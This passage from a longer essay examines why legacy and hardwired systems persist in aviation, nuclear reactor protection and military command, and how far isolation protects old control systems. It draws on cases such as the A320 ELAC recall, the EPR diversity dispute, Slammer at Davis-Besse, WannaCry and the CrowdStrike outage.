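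Feynman called the software checking "of the highest quality" but criticised the computers as obsolete. Suppliers of such old machines were becoming hard to find, and modern computers would have been faster and much more reliable. NASA had not changed the hardware in about 15 years, because replacing the software and checking a new system as thoroughly would have taken an enormous effort.

Some managers wanted to save money by cutting the tests, because the software had done so well. Feynman objected that even a small change in one part of a program can cause errors in another. He argued that NASA should make fewer changes and test each of them as thoroughly as before.

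The shuttle first flew with an upgraded computer, the AP-101S, in April 1991. It had about two and a half times the memory of its predecessor and up to three times the speed, in roughly half the space. IBM designed it to run the existing software with little modification, so NASA could replace the hardware without rewriting the software from scratch. The new semiconductor memory was more vulnerable to radiation than the magnetic rings it replaced, so IBM had to add circuits to find and correct flipped bits. The AP-101S flew until the shuttle retired in 2011, 20 years after its first flight.

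### The Airbus A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025, over the Gulf* (2026). *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, adds that the dive lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The dive probably began during a switchover involving an elevator aileron computer (ELAC), one of two that control the surfaces that pitch and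 roll the aircraft.

Airbus' *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), an alert sent to airlines on 28 November, concerned the ELAC B computer running software version L104. Airbus had found that solar flares could disrupt this combination and, in the worst case, cause the elevators to move far enough to exceed the strength of the airframe. Earlier software for the same computer was unaffected, and Airbus told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. EASA and the FAA made the instruction compulsory the same day, allowing only a few flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base.

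Airbus (2025) said around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. The number that went back to L103+ is less certain, because some aircraft on the initial lists did not need the work. American Airlines had identified about 340 of its 480 A320-family aircraft but expected the final number to be lower, according to Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320 after plane has sudden altitude*. The FAA estimated in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that about 550 of the 2,007 US aircraft covered by its order needed changing.

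Mechanics could load the old software into the existing computers on most aircraft, but had to replace the computers on others. *Europe's Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* (CTV News) cites industry sources who said about two-thirds of the jets would need only a brief grounding. *Airbus Warns A320 Fleet Needs Software Fix After Incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reports that about 1,000 older jets could not take the quick update. Airbus allowed three hours of labour per aircraft. By 1 December, three days after the alert, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix.

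The disruption varied by airline. Wizz Air finished work on all its affected aircraft overnight, according to AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?*. Jetstar, with 34 of its 86 A320s affected, cancelled about 90 flights, and Air New Zealand cancelled 27, according to CAPA's *South Pacific airlines report impacts from A320 family ELAC software issue*.

The fix was quick because L103+ was already approved. Airbus did not have to diagnose the fault fully, write a correction and take it through the steps described above while the aircraft sat on the ground. L103+ already had part numbers, stocks of computers, written installation procedures and a service record. Airlines could tell which aircraft carried L104 by checking the part number on each computer, because certification requires a precise record of every version. Boeing had no approved earlier version to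 go back to when regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA did not clear the aircraft to fly again until November 2020.

Going back to the earlier version still took some engineering judgement. Airbus had to suspend restrictions in its parts catalogue on which computers could replace which, and airlines had to amend their flight manuals to match the older software. An approved earlier version is useful only while it remains compatible with the rest of the aircraft, and someone has to keep checking that.

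### What investigators have found since

In its first public statement, Airbus (2025) blamed "intense solar radiation". SIDC doubts that the Sun was responsible, since no burst of solar protons was in progress that day, and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. The evidence for radiation is indirect because, according to SIDC, Airbus reached that explanation by testing others on a simulator with real aircraft components and eliminating them.

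A strong solar storm occurred on 11 and 12 November, after the incident and before the recall. SIDC reports that radiation at cruising altitude rose to nearly ten times its usual level, enough to cause around 60 errors an hour in each gigabyte of memory. Aircraft with L104 were still in service because Airbus had not yet sent its alert.

Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other computer channels did not cross-check, and that the software lacked enough protection of its own, such as triple copies of critical data. This is a guess, but it fits an EASA notice that describes the problem as a susceptibility introduced by a software update. If he is right, the developers missed how a new function affected an existing protection, which a change-impact analysis is supposed to catch.

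The NTSB was still investigating in May 2026. In July EASA replaced its emergency order with *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which keeps the ban on L104 and lets airlines install later versions that Airbus approves. The directive still describes the computer's malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". The case for returning to L103+ did not depend on knowing the cause, because the older version was already available and waiting could have led to the loss of an aircraft.

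### What slow approval gains and costs

L104 was itself a safety improvement. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists it among changes that keep the aircraft's automatic protections working in more situations. It was part of an Airbus programme to bring older models closer to the safety standard of the A350, which entered service in 2015. A320 passengers thus waited years for protections that the A350 already had, and many then lost them again over a weekend.

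Certification causes only part of such delays, because airlines also have to decide to buy an improvement and find time to install it. An earlier ELAC update shows how hard it is to separate the causes. In 2005 the FAA required A320 operators to install version L83 or L91. It later required L97+, which was better at detecting blocked sensors that could trigger the automatic protections by mistake, according to the US Department of Transportation. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* dates the European order for L97+ to June 2015. That was ten years after the FAA's 2005 requirement, but regulators first had to discover that the older versions were not good enough.

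The work required for approval also affects which improvements manufacturers attempt. If a small correction needs much the same paperwork and many of the same tests as a large one, manufacturers have reason to save up several and release them together. Users then wait longer for the first correction, and when something goes wrong it is harder to tell which change was responsible. Withdrawing the release removes the good changes along with the bad one.

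But slow approval also prevents changes that nobody can justify and gives independent engineers a chance to find errors in the rest. Nobody can count how many accidents this has prevented. The A320 recall shows a different benefit more clearly. Regulators had to withdraw L104 even though it had been certified, but the certification process had left airlines with a documented older version that they could reinstall in about three hours.

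## Why nuclear reactors keep protection systems without software

Airbus could withdraw L104 because the fault appeared in flight and airlines had an older version available. A fault in a nuclear reactor's protection system can stay hidden for much longer. The system shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong, and it may go a year or more without having to act.

Engineers use the word "demand" for each occasion when a protection system has to act. The zero-failure bound works for demands as well as hours, so 30,000 demands without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If all of the world's 400 or so reactors had the same system and each needed it once a year, reaching 30,000 demands would take 75 years. But reactors are too varied for their records to be pooled so simply, as Downer argues. Regulators therefore want other grounds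 for confidence. One is diversity, which in some plants means adding a second protection system that has no software.

### How a reactor shuts itself down

A pressurised water reactor, the most common type, normally runs at about 155 bar. A leak would lower the pressure, so suppose that the designers want the reactor to shut down at 130 bar. The shutdown, called a trip or scram, has five steps:

1. Four separate sensors measure the pressure.
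2. Each sensor feeds its own channel, which compares the reading with the 130-bar threshold and sends a trip signal if the reading is lower.
3. Voting logic counts the signals and acts if at least two of the four channels agree. One faulty channel can neither shut the reactor down by mistake nor prevent a shutdown.
4. Circuit breakers open and cut the power to the electromagnetic grips that hold the control rods above the core.
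5. The rods fall into the core within a few seconds and absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction.

A power cut also releases the rods, so many electrical faults shut the reactor down instead of leaving it unprotected. In boiling water reactors, high-pressure water pushes the rods in from below. The fuel keeps giving off heat after a shutdown, so the protection system has to start emergency cooling if the normal cooling fails.

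Engineers can build the second and third steps with or without software.

| | Hardwired system | Software system |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the threshold | A circuit switches when the sensor's signal crosses a set level | A processor turns the signal into a number and compares it with a stored value many times a second |
| Voting | Any two trip signals break a circuit of relays or similar devices | Processors exchange trip signals over data links and count them |
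| Finding faults | Technicians test each channel at intervals | The system also tests itself continuously |
| Faults that channels may share | A bad batch of parts, or poor maintenance | The same, plus any error in the program |

Software can also do calculations that are difficult with fixed circuits, such as combining several measurements to estimate how close the fuel is to overheating. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began receiving applications for digital protection equipment in the 1970s, according to its *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2022). NRC staff accept that digital equipment is more reliable in some ways, but they worry that one design error could disable every channel at once.

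### The arithmetic of shared failures

By Downer's sum for backups, two independent channels that each fail once in 10,000 demands will fail together once in 100 million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both. The chance of a shared failure is

0.05 × 1/10,000 = 1/200,000

Coincidental failures add less than one in 100 million to this, which makes almost no difference. The pair is about 500 times less reliable than first calculated.

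| Share of failures common to both channels | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million demands |
| 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 5% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| All | 1 in 10,000 |

Adding more channels of the same kind barely improves these figures, because the shared cause disables the new channels too.

Engineers can estimate the percentage of shared failures in physical parts from maintenance records. This is harder for software because identical copies of a program contain the same errors. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp surveyed research, standards and civil aircraft programmes in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* and found that engineers recognised the danger but had no preferred way of guarding against it.

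A separate hardwired system can help a great deal even if it is less reliable than the software. Suppose that both channels in the example run the same program, and that errors in it cause the shared 5 per cent of failures. Suppose also that the hardwired system fails once in 1,000 demands, ten times as often as either software channel. If its failures are independent of theirs, all three will fail together only once in 200 million demands. Adding a third channel that runs the same program instead would leave the figure at about one in 200,000.

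This benefit disappears quickly if the systems have something else in common. If they shared sensors that failed together once in 10 million demands, the combined figure would be slightly worse than one in 10 million. If the designers had miscalculated the 130-bar threshold, both systems would use the wrong value.

Hardware without software can also suffer common-cause failures. In February 1983 both trip breakers at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey failed to open on an automatic signal, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. The following year the NRC required American plants to have equipment, separate from the trip system, to limit the consequences of a failed trip.

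An NRC document commenting on the staff's arguments says that the case for diversity has an "incontestably solid core", but reports no known attempt to quantify the benefit beyond that. The figures above illustrate how the benefit works, but nobody knows the true percentage of shared failures for a particular pair of programs.

### Sizewell B and Darlington

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk that began generating in 1995, has a computerised primary protection system. Its secondary system uses laddics, ladder-shaped magnetic devices from the 1950s that perform logic without software. *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture* (2009), a letter from the Health and Safety Executive, which then regulated nuclear safety in Britain, gives the safety claims for both systems. The claim for the computerised system alone was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. For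 the most frequent faults, the claim for the two systems together was no more than one in 10 million. If the two fail independently, the secondary system can fail once in 1,000 demands and still meet the combined claim.

Ontario Hydro relied more heavily on software at its Darlington plant, where the first reactor started up around 1990. Darlington has two shutdown systems that stop the reaction in different ways, one by dropping rods and the other by injecting a neutron-absorbing liquid, but both depend on software to determine when to act. Canada's regulator delayed the licence while reviewers compared the programs with their requirements in detail. It then allowed the plant to run on the understanding that Ontario Hydro would rewrite the software to make it easier to check and maintain.

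Darlington shows that a regulator can accept software in both shutdown systems, but only after a great deal of checking. At Sizewell B, the laddic system made safety less dependent on proving the software correct.

### The dispute over the EPR

The EPR is a large pressurised water reactor designed by the French companies EDF and Areva. Its original protection design used two software platforms. Teleperm XS, developed for the nuclear industry, ran the main protection system. SPPA-T2000, a conventional industrial platform, ran the plant in normal operation and provided backup protection. The same company had originally developed both.

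EDF and Areva claimed that Teleperm XS would fail no more than once in 100,000 demands and SPPA-T2000 no more than once in 10,000. Multiplied together, these figures gave a combined claim of one failure in a billion demands. HSE objected that nuclear standards and guidance normally limit claims for a computer-based system to one failure in 10,000 demands. The combined claim was also 100 times stronger than Sizewell B's, although Sizewell B had a hardware backup and the EPR did not. If 1 per cent of Teleperm failures also disabled SPPA-T2000, the pair would fail about once in 10 million demands, 100 times as often as claimed.

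The companies could not easily switch to more modest, credible figures, because their own study showed that these would probably push the plant's calculated risk close to, or above, HSE's basic limits. HSE also criticised the many connections between systems, because less important computers could send instructions to the protection system. In Britain, protection systems normally sent information out but received none from systems of a lower safety class.

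Finland's regulator, STUK, had first raised queries in December 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*. HSE followed in April 2009 and the French regulator, ASN, in October. On 2 November the three said in ASN's *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (2009) that the safety systems were not sufficiently independent of the control systems used in normal operation, so both might fail together. EDF, Areva and the other prospective operators agreed to change the design. Areva pointed out that nobody had questioned the actual safety of the EPR.

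The joint statement did not require a hardwired backup and let each country adopt its own solution. The design of Olkiluoto 3 in Finland already included one, and HSE had suggested one as a possible solution for Britain. EDF and Areva added a hardwired backup to the British design, which is now under construction at Hinkley Point C in Somerset.

HSE's nuclear regulators became the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in 2011. By the time of ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), the companies had also lowered their reliability claims for the software and made communication from the protection system one-way. They also had to deal with the obsolescence of one of the software platforms, SPPA-T2000, years before the British plant would run, even though that platform was newer technology than the hardwired system.

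At Flamanville 3 in Normandy, EDF kept both software platforms and copied some of SPPA-T2000's protection functions onto Teleperm XS. ASN accepted this in April 2012 (ASN, 2012). It had been particularly concerned that it could not confirm the safety of SPPA-T2000, and the copied functions protect the plant if that platform fails during certain accidents. They offer less protection against an error common to both platforms, which was a central concern in Britain. ONR (2024), in a review of its influence on the EPR, attributes the difference from the British solution to Flamanville's design being further along.

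Hinkley Point C meets the test for deliberate retention better than most of the cases so far. An all-software design was available, the developers gave it up under pressure from the regulator, and letters from the time record the safety reasons. The equipment is new, but the designers kept an older way of building it.

### What the backup cost and gained

In January 2024 NNB GenCo, the EDF company building Hinkley Point C, announced further delays and higher costs. It said it had made 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations, adding 35 per cent more steel and 25 per cent more concrete. When ONR asked which changes mattered most, the company listed those needed to support its software reliability claims and changes to heating, ventilation and cooling, among others. It said the consequences included doubling the protection system's cabinets from 18 to 36 and adding a floor to two safeguard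 buildings.

ONR could not identify all 7,000 changes. It believes that about 2,000 came from the detailed design phase, and that only 7 per cent of the changes in that phase had a significant impact on safety, cost or schedule. It estimates that the changes to the safeguard buildings for the control and ventilation systems added less than 2 per cent to the concrete in the main civil works. However, ONR agrees that the backup took substantial design, development, testing and approval work, needed more building space and cooling, and was harder to deliver than EDF and Areva had expected. Neither the developer's concrete total nor ONR's percentage gives the cost of the backup.

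British law would have let the developers refuse the change if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit. ONR says they never made this argument, even as the costs became clearer. That is some evidence they considered the backup worthwhile, but they may also have feared that a dispute would cause more delay. ONR concluded that the changes were proportionate, though it was judging its own decisions.

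The review also describes a later benefit. An attacker who took control of the plant's computers could not reprogram a hardwired system, which could still shut the reactor down. ONR says that this alone would now be a compelling reason to have one, and that without a hardwired system the operator would have to put much more effort into protecting the software. A computer worm had already disabled a safety display at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2003, but protection against attack was not the main reason for the backup in 2009. The benefit is therefore better evidence that the decision was valuable than that the regulators foresaw the threat.

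### American policy since 1993

NRC staff took a similar position at first, saying in 1991 that they would require some diversity, such as a reliable analog backup. Analog equipment represents measurements as continuously varying signals, and the analog protection systems in older American plants contain no software.

The staff set out their detailed proposals in a 1993 paper, SECY-93-087. The agency's commissioners, who set its policy, approved a revised version that year. It had four requirements:

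- The applicant must assess whether the plant could cope with a common-cause failure in its digital systems.
- The assessment must consider such a failure during each accident that the plant's safety analysis covers.
- If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant must have a different means of performing that function or another suitable one.
- The control room must have independent displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions.

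The policy allowed the alternative to be another digital system instead of a hardwired one, as long as the same failure was unlikely to disable it, according to the text reproduced by the National Academies. Ordinary industrial equipment could qualify if it was good enough, and so could action by operators if they had enough time and information. The staff had wanted the manual controls hardwired, but the commissioners treated that as general guidance and left whether it was practical to be decided case by case, according to the NRC.

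In August 2022 the staff proposed relaxing the policy that a serious common-cause failure always called for a diverse alternative, however unlikely the failure was. Under the proposal, applicants could use risk calculations to show that other measures were enough. An applicant could assume that the software had failed and calculate how much that increased the risk of an accident. But it could not claim that good design had made the failure too improbable to matter, because experience was too limited to estimate that probability with confidence.

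The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, wanted to extend the use of risk information to the control-room displays and manual controls. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff thought this impractical because operators without independent controls could not take over if a common-cause failure disabled the digital system.

The commissioners approved the new policy with edits on 25 May 2023. The final text in NRC's *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (2023) is more flexible on this point than the staff had proposed. It requires independent controls for "risk-informed critical safety functions" but lets an applicant propose a different approach if the plant has a comparable level of safety. Applicants must still provide a diverse alternative where a failure would significantly increase risk and they cannot show that other measures are adequate.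 The agency issued detailed guidance in 2024 in its *Final Revision to Branch Technical Position 7-19*.

### Limerick

The main American test of a large digital replacement is at Limerick, a Pennsylvania plant with two boiling water reactors. In January 2026 the NRC approved a plan by its owner, Constellation, to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital protection system. According to NRC (2026), Limerick is the first operating plant it has authorised to do this, and much of the American fleet still relies on analog controls. Smaller digital projects came earlier. In August 2021, for example, the NRC approved an upgrade of the computers that help protect the reactor core at Waterford 3 in Louisiana.

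Limerick's new system will control reactor trips, emergency core cooling and several related functions. For each function, four channels will compare readings with thresholds and pass the results to voting logic, as described in Constellation's *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply RICT Applications* (2026). The backup, called the Diverse Protection System, is also digital but uses a separate platform, Ovation, according to Schumacher's *I&amp;C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (2024). Limerick thus relies on differences between digital systems, as Flamanville 3 does, while Hinkley Point C has a backup without software.

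Constellation (2026) put the cost of the project at $167 million and said it would improve reliability, fault diagnosis and resistance to cyberattack. The first two are plausible benefits of digital equipment. The third is harder to accept for the protection system, because the analog circuits being replaced have no software to attack, and Constellation did not explain the claim.

The new protection system does not yet appear to be in use. Constellation (2026) announced in June that it had finished refuelling Unit 1, but the work it listed did not include the protection system. In July it asked the NRC for related licence changes, which would take effect after the outage in which each unit receives the system, but it gave no date. Before Unit 1 can restart with the new equipment, Constellation must finish testing whether the equipment can withstand earthquakes, environmental conditions and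 electromagnetic interference.

### Does the demand for diversity delay safer equipment?

The industry objects that strict diversity rules leave plants with analog equipment that cannot detect many of its own faults. This can be a real disadvantage. Suppose that an analog channel fails silently once in 100 years and technicians test it every three months. A failure will last about six weeks on average before they find it, so the channel will be out of action about 1/800 of the time. If a digital channel failed equally often but detected 90 per cent of its failures immediately, and technicians repaired those quickly, it would be out of action only about 1/8,000 of the time.

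But self-testing is much better at finding broken parts than mistaken instructions. A program that uses the wrong formula can pass every self-test in every channel that runs it. In the earlier example of two channels with 5 per cent shared failures, suppose self-testing eliminated nine-tenths of the independent failures but none of the shared ones. Each channel would become much more reliable, but the pair would still fail together about once in 200,000 demands.

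Concern about common-cause failure appears to have slowed digital upgrades. Zhang, Bao and colleagues say in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* that digital equipment would greatly benefit existing plants, but that software common-cause failure remains an obstacle to approving it. *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024), however, says that changes to the approval process had largely removed earlier barriers, but companies remained reluctant because of the regulatory and financial risks they saw in being the first to use digital equipment for a reactor protection system.

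Regulators reply that self-testing does not address the failure that worries them. NRC staff agree that digital technology can improve safety, but they will not assume that shared software errors are rare without a reliable estimate of how often they occur. The NRC's 2023 policy gives applicants other ways to show that a plant is safe, and the agency has let them use a second digital system as the backup since 1993. ONR has also cited Olkiluoto 3 as evidence that asking for a hardwired backup was reasonable.

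Limerick's approval took more than three years, from September 2022 to January 2026, but diversity was only one possible cause of delay. The approval letter, NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), lists 30 supplements to the application. One replaced the entire original application because Constellation had included confidential commercial information in the public version. At least two of the 2025 supplements dealt with whether the equipment would withstand earthquakes and other physical stresses, which Constellation would have had to show regardless of the NRC's diversity policy.

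## How isolation protects old control systems, and where it fails

The hardwired backup at Hinkley Point C is hard to hack because it has no program to change. Most old control systems do have programs, and a long record without failures does not prove that they are safe from attack, because an attacker looks for conditions that the system has not met. People who favor keeping these systems still often argue that age protects them.

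### Three claims about old systems

People who call an old system secure may mean that attackers cannot reach it, that few people know how to attack it, or that it has fewer functions to attack.

Whether attackers can reach a system depends on its connections. Old equipment is often isolated because it predates widespread networking, but an engineer can add a modem to a 1970s controller or leave a new one unconnected. Newer technology can also improve isolation. A data diode, for example, is a link with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so a plant can send readings out but nothing can travel back in.

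Even an air-gapped system can be infected, because people carry files across the gap. The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though the plant's control network had no internet connection. The worm probably arrived on a USB drive or a contractor's computer.

The rarer a system is, the fewer people know how to attack it. Technologies often become rarer with age, but attackers know Windows XP, released in 2001, very well because hundreds of millions of people used it. An attacker facing a rare machine has to find manuals and perhaps buy another one to practise on. That may put off a criminal who has easier targets, but a government has the resources to do this. Whoever built Stuxnet had studied the particular controllers and motors at Natanz. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs advised in 1883 that a military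 cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, and security engineers now apply the same rule to computers. Rarity also weakens the defence, because the operator has trouble finding people who understand the machine.

How many functions a system has depends on its design. Any function that accepts outside input, such as a web page for changing settings, gives an attacker something to try. A relay has no such functions. Old programs are often small because memory was expensive, while an ordinary modern computer comes with many functions that a control room will never use. But engineers can also build a new device that does only one job, and old programs tend to gain functions over the years.

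Only rarity, then, has much to do with age itself, and it is the weakest of the three protections.

### The floppy disks in America's nuclear command system

The best-known argument that age makes a system more secure is about the Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), which the US Air Force uses to send orders and other messages to nuclear forces. *Legacy Systems*, a May 2016 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), dates the system to 1963. By 2016 it ran on an IBM Series/1, a computer introduced in 1976, and used 8-inch floppy disks that held 80 kilobytes each. It had 175 users across missile, bomber, tanker and other commands.

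SACCS is one of several overlapping ways of sending these messages, so its failure alone would not cut off the forces. The Air Force calls it "non-survivable" in its budget papers, meaning planners do not count on it to keep working through a nuclear attack.

The disks became famous in April 2014, when the CBS programme *60 Minutes* visited an underground launch control centre in Wyoming. Major General Jack Weinstein, who commanded the missile force, said engineers had analysed the system a few years earlier. They concluded that it was "extremely secure" from hackers, partly because it was so old and not connected to the internet, according to CBS News' *Inside America's missile fields*. Journalists made the argument from rarity, with Motherboard repeating Ars Technica's point that few hackers have experience breaking into computers from the 1960s.

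Defense One's *Nuclear arsenal finds security in 8-inch floppy disks* (2014) gave cost as another reason for keeping the old equipment, and put the price of modernising the launch facilities at $352 billion over ten years. That figure appears to be a mistake, because CBS News attributes a similar one, $355 billion, to the Congressional Budget Office as the cost of maintaining and upgrading all of the country's nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers. GAO put the cost of replacing SACCS at $60 million.

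When GAO's report drew attention to the disks again in 2016, a Pentagon spokeswoman said the system remained in use because "in short, it still works", as quoted in WGBH's *U.S. Nuclear System Relies on Outdated Technology Such as Floppy Disks* (2016). The Pentagon did not mention security. The Air Force was already planning to replace the disks by the end of 2017 and the whole system in fiscal year 2020.

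In its budget request, *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications* (2017), the U.S. Air Force told Congress that some SACCS equipment was beyond repair and that the system might stop working when the spares ran out. It added that the new equipment "resolves cybersecurity issues", without saying what the issues were. This conflicts with the idea that age made SACCS secure. Both accounts could be true, since a system that outsiders cannot reach may still have weak protection against someone who gets inside. But they cannot both be the reason for the same decision, and by the test for deliberate retention, SACCS looks more like a system awaiting a late replacement than one the Air Force kept for its security.

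In June 2019, the Air Force replaced the floppy disks with solid-state storage but kept the computers. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron ran the system, told the trade publication C4ISRNET that October, "You can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address." An IP address is a number identifying a device on the internet or a similar network.

Rossi was right that a hacker at home could not connect to SACCS in the usual way. But SACCS is itself a network. Cason says in *3-D printing solves maintenance issue* that the squadron's repair shop supports 252 sites. Someone with access to a site, a communications line or a maintenance computer might be able to attack it without the internet.

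The system also contains new code. Insinna's C4ISRNET report, *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system finally got rid of*, describes young Air Force programmers constantly rewriting the software, especially the parts that missile crews see. Each update has to get from the programmers' machines into SACCS, which gives an attacker a possible route in. The new code also lacks the hardware's decades of service.

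Oakes reports in *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home* that by March 2020 the IBM core had run without interruption for more than 40 years. The Air Force was building a new data centre for it and planned to add commercial equipment and a centre to watch for intrusions. Rossi warned that running the commercial systems the way his squadron ran the old one would be dangerous. His warning is better evidence for the value of isolation than the remark about IP addresses. Isolation had let the squadron manage without defences that a more connected system would need from the start.

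The replacement is still unfinished. HigherGov's *Worldwide Joint Strategic Communications*, a summary of budget papers for fiscal years 2025 and 2026, lists it in the same early development phase that it entered in 2016. The Air Force now plans to deliver it in steps through fiscal year 2030. The plans still include modernising the mainframe, so the old core is probably still in use. The new system will use the Internet Protocol, so its parts will have IP addresses, but the Air Force won't necessarily connect them to the public internet. According to HigherGov's yearly figures, the research budget for the replacement and some related systems totalled about $150 million from 2016 to 2024, compared with GAO's estimate of $60 million for the full replacement.

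No successful attack on SACCS has become public. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because the Air Force would have strong reasons to keep such an attack secret.

### A worm at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant

The Slammer worm shows the effect of isolation more clearly, because it reached some of the equipment in a nuclear plant but not the rest. On 25 January 2003 it infected at least 75,000 computers around the world, most of them within ten minutes. It sent out so many copies of itself that networks stopped working, though it carried no instructions to damage anything.

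The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had a firewall that would have blocked the Slammer worm, but a contractor's connection to the plant's business network bypassed it. Slammer entered through that connection and spread from the business network to the plant network, where it infected a server without Microsoft's fix. Microsoft had released the fix six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it.

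The flood of traffic disabled the plant's process computer for about six hours and, for nearly five hours, the safety parameter display, which shows the most important reactor readings on one screen. Both had analog backups, which kept working. The reactor had already been shut down for almost a year because of corrosion, so operators did not have to handle an emergency with the backups alone.

The worm attacked a database program that Microsoft released in 2000, so the plant's newer equipment failed. The older analog instruments survived because they had no network connection and no software to infect. Their rarity made no difference, since nobody had chosen Davis-Besse as a target.

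The plant was also less isolated than its managers thought. A firewall protects only the connections that pass through it, and a contractor or maintenance engineer can add one that bypasses it without telling anyone. Business networks are a common route to control equipment, and the attackers who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 got in that way. An operator who relies on isolation therefore has to keep checking for new connections.

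### WannaCry and the versions of Windows it hit

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files for ransom, spread around the world on 12 May 2017. Britain's National Audit Office found that the worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England. It infected 34 of those trusts and another 603 organisations, mostly family doctors' practices. Hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments, and some diverted ambulances.

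Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014, was a minor part of the problem, though many early reports blamed it. It ran on only about 5 per cent of NHS computers, and the auditors found that most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported. Worldwide, about 98 per cent of the infections seen by the security company Kaspersky were on Windows 7. Researchers who tried the worm on XP found that the computer usually crashed before the worm could take hold, which left it unusable but kept it from infecting others.

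| Version of Windows | Fix available before the attack? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| XP | Not to ordinary users; Microsoft released one publicly a day later | Usually crashed without spreading the worm |
| 7 | Yes, from 14 March 2017 | Made up most of the infections |
| 10 | Yes, from 14 March 2017 | Had the flaw, but the worm's method of spreading did not work on it |

XP's resistance came from a bug in the attackers' code, which they could have corrected, so nobody could have relied on it. The flaw they exploited was in a file-sharing protocol from the 1980s that Microsoft had kept in newer versions of Windows for compatibility with older equipment. Old functions kept in new products can therefore give attackers more to try without giving the owner any of the benefits of an old machine.

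The infected trusts had time to act. Microsoft released the fix 59 days before the attack, and NHS Digital, which ran the health service's shared computer systems, sent alerts in March and April. The auditors concluded that even without the fix, trusts could have protected themselves by managing their firewalls properly.

Isolating systems at short notice also caused disruption. Of the 80 affected trusts, 46 had no infection but still had problems, partly because staff shut down email and other systems as a precaution. Hospitals also disconnected scanners and other diagnostic machines that needed the network to deliver their results. An operator who plans to disconnect equipment during an attack has to know beforehand that it will still be useful on its own.

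### When the update causes the failure

The CrowdStrike outage shows that installing every update as soon as it appears is risky, although Slammer and WannaCry are reasons to do so. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a mistake can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a small file to help the software recognise attacks. The file required the software to check 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed Windows.

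CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres lost systems on the same morning. This was a common-cause failure, triggered by a security product that organisations often ran on their backup computers as well.

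The 8.5 million machines were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many of them ran important services, because the operators of such services are the most likely to buy extra security software. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to one in a hundred of the affected machines and watched them for an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company adopted staged releases like this after the outage. Customers could already keep the main program one or two versions behind the latest, but that setting did not cover the small, frequent update files, so the machines of customers who had chosen an older version crashed too.

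Southwest Airlines kept flying while its American rivals cancelled thousands of flights, and a popular story wrongly credits this to its computers running Windows 3.1, an operating system from 1992. The story began with a post on X, whose writer later admitted that he had been trolling. Websites that repeated it cited an earlier newspaper article, which said only that some of the airline's crew-scheduling programs looked as though they had been designed for Windows 95.

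The more likely explanation is that Southwest did not depend on CrowdStrike. Even a modern Windows computer was safe from the file if it did not run CrowdStrike's software. Southwest's experience is also not a good argument for keeping old software. In December 2022 its crew-scheduling systems could not keep up with the changes caused by a winter storm, and it cancelled more than 16,000 flights.

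An isolated computer receives neither worms nor faulty updates because it has no network connection. But an operator can get much of the protection against faulty updates on new equipment by turning off automatic updates and testing each one before installing it.

The dates of these incidents suggest that a short delay used to be a reasonable compromise. A hospital that tested every update for two weeks would have had the WannaCry fix in place more than six weeks before the attack. If it had applied the same rule to security files, it would never have installed CrowdStrike's faulty one. The compromise works only if attackers need more than two weeks to exploit a flaw after its fix is released.

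### What AI has changed for old code

AI models have made that assumption much less safe. They have also weakened the protection that old software gets from being rare. Finding a serious flaw used to take an expert weeks, and the few people who could do it had little reason to spend that time on an obscure controller.

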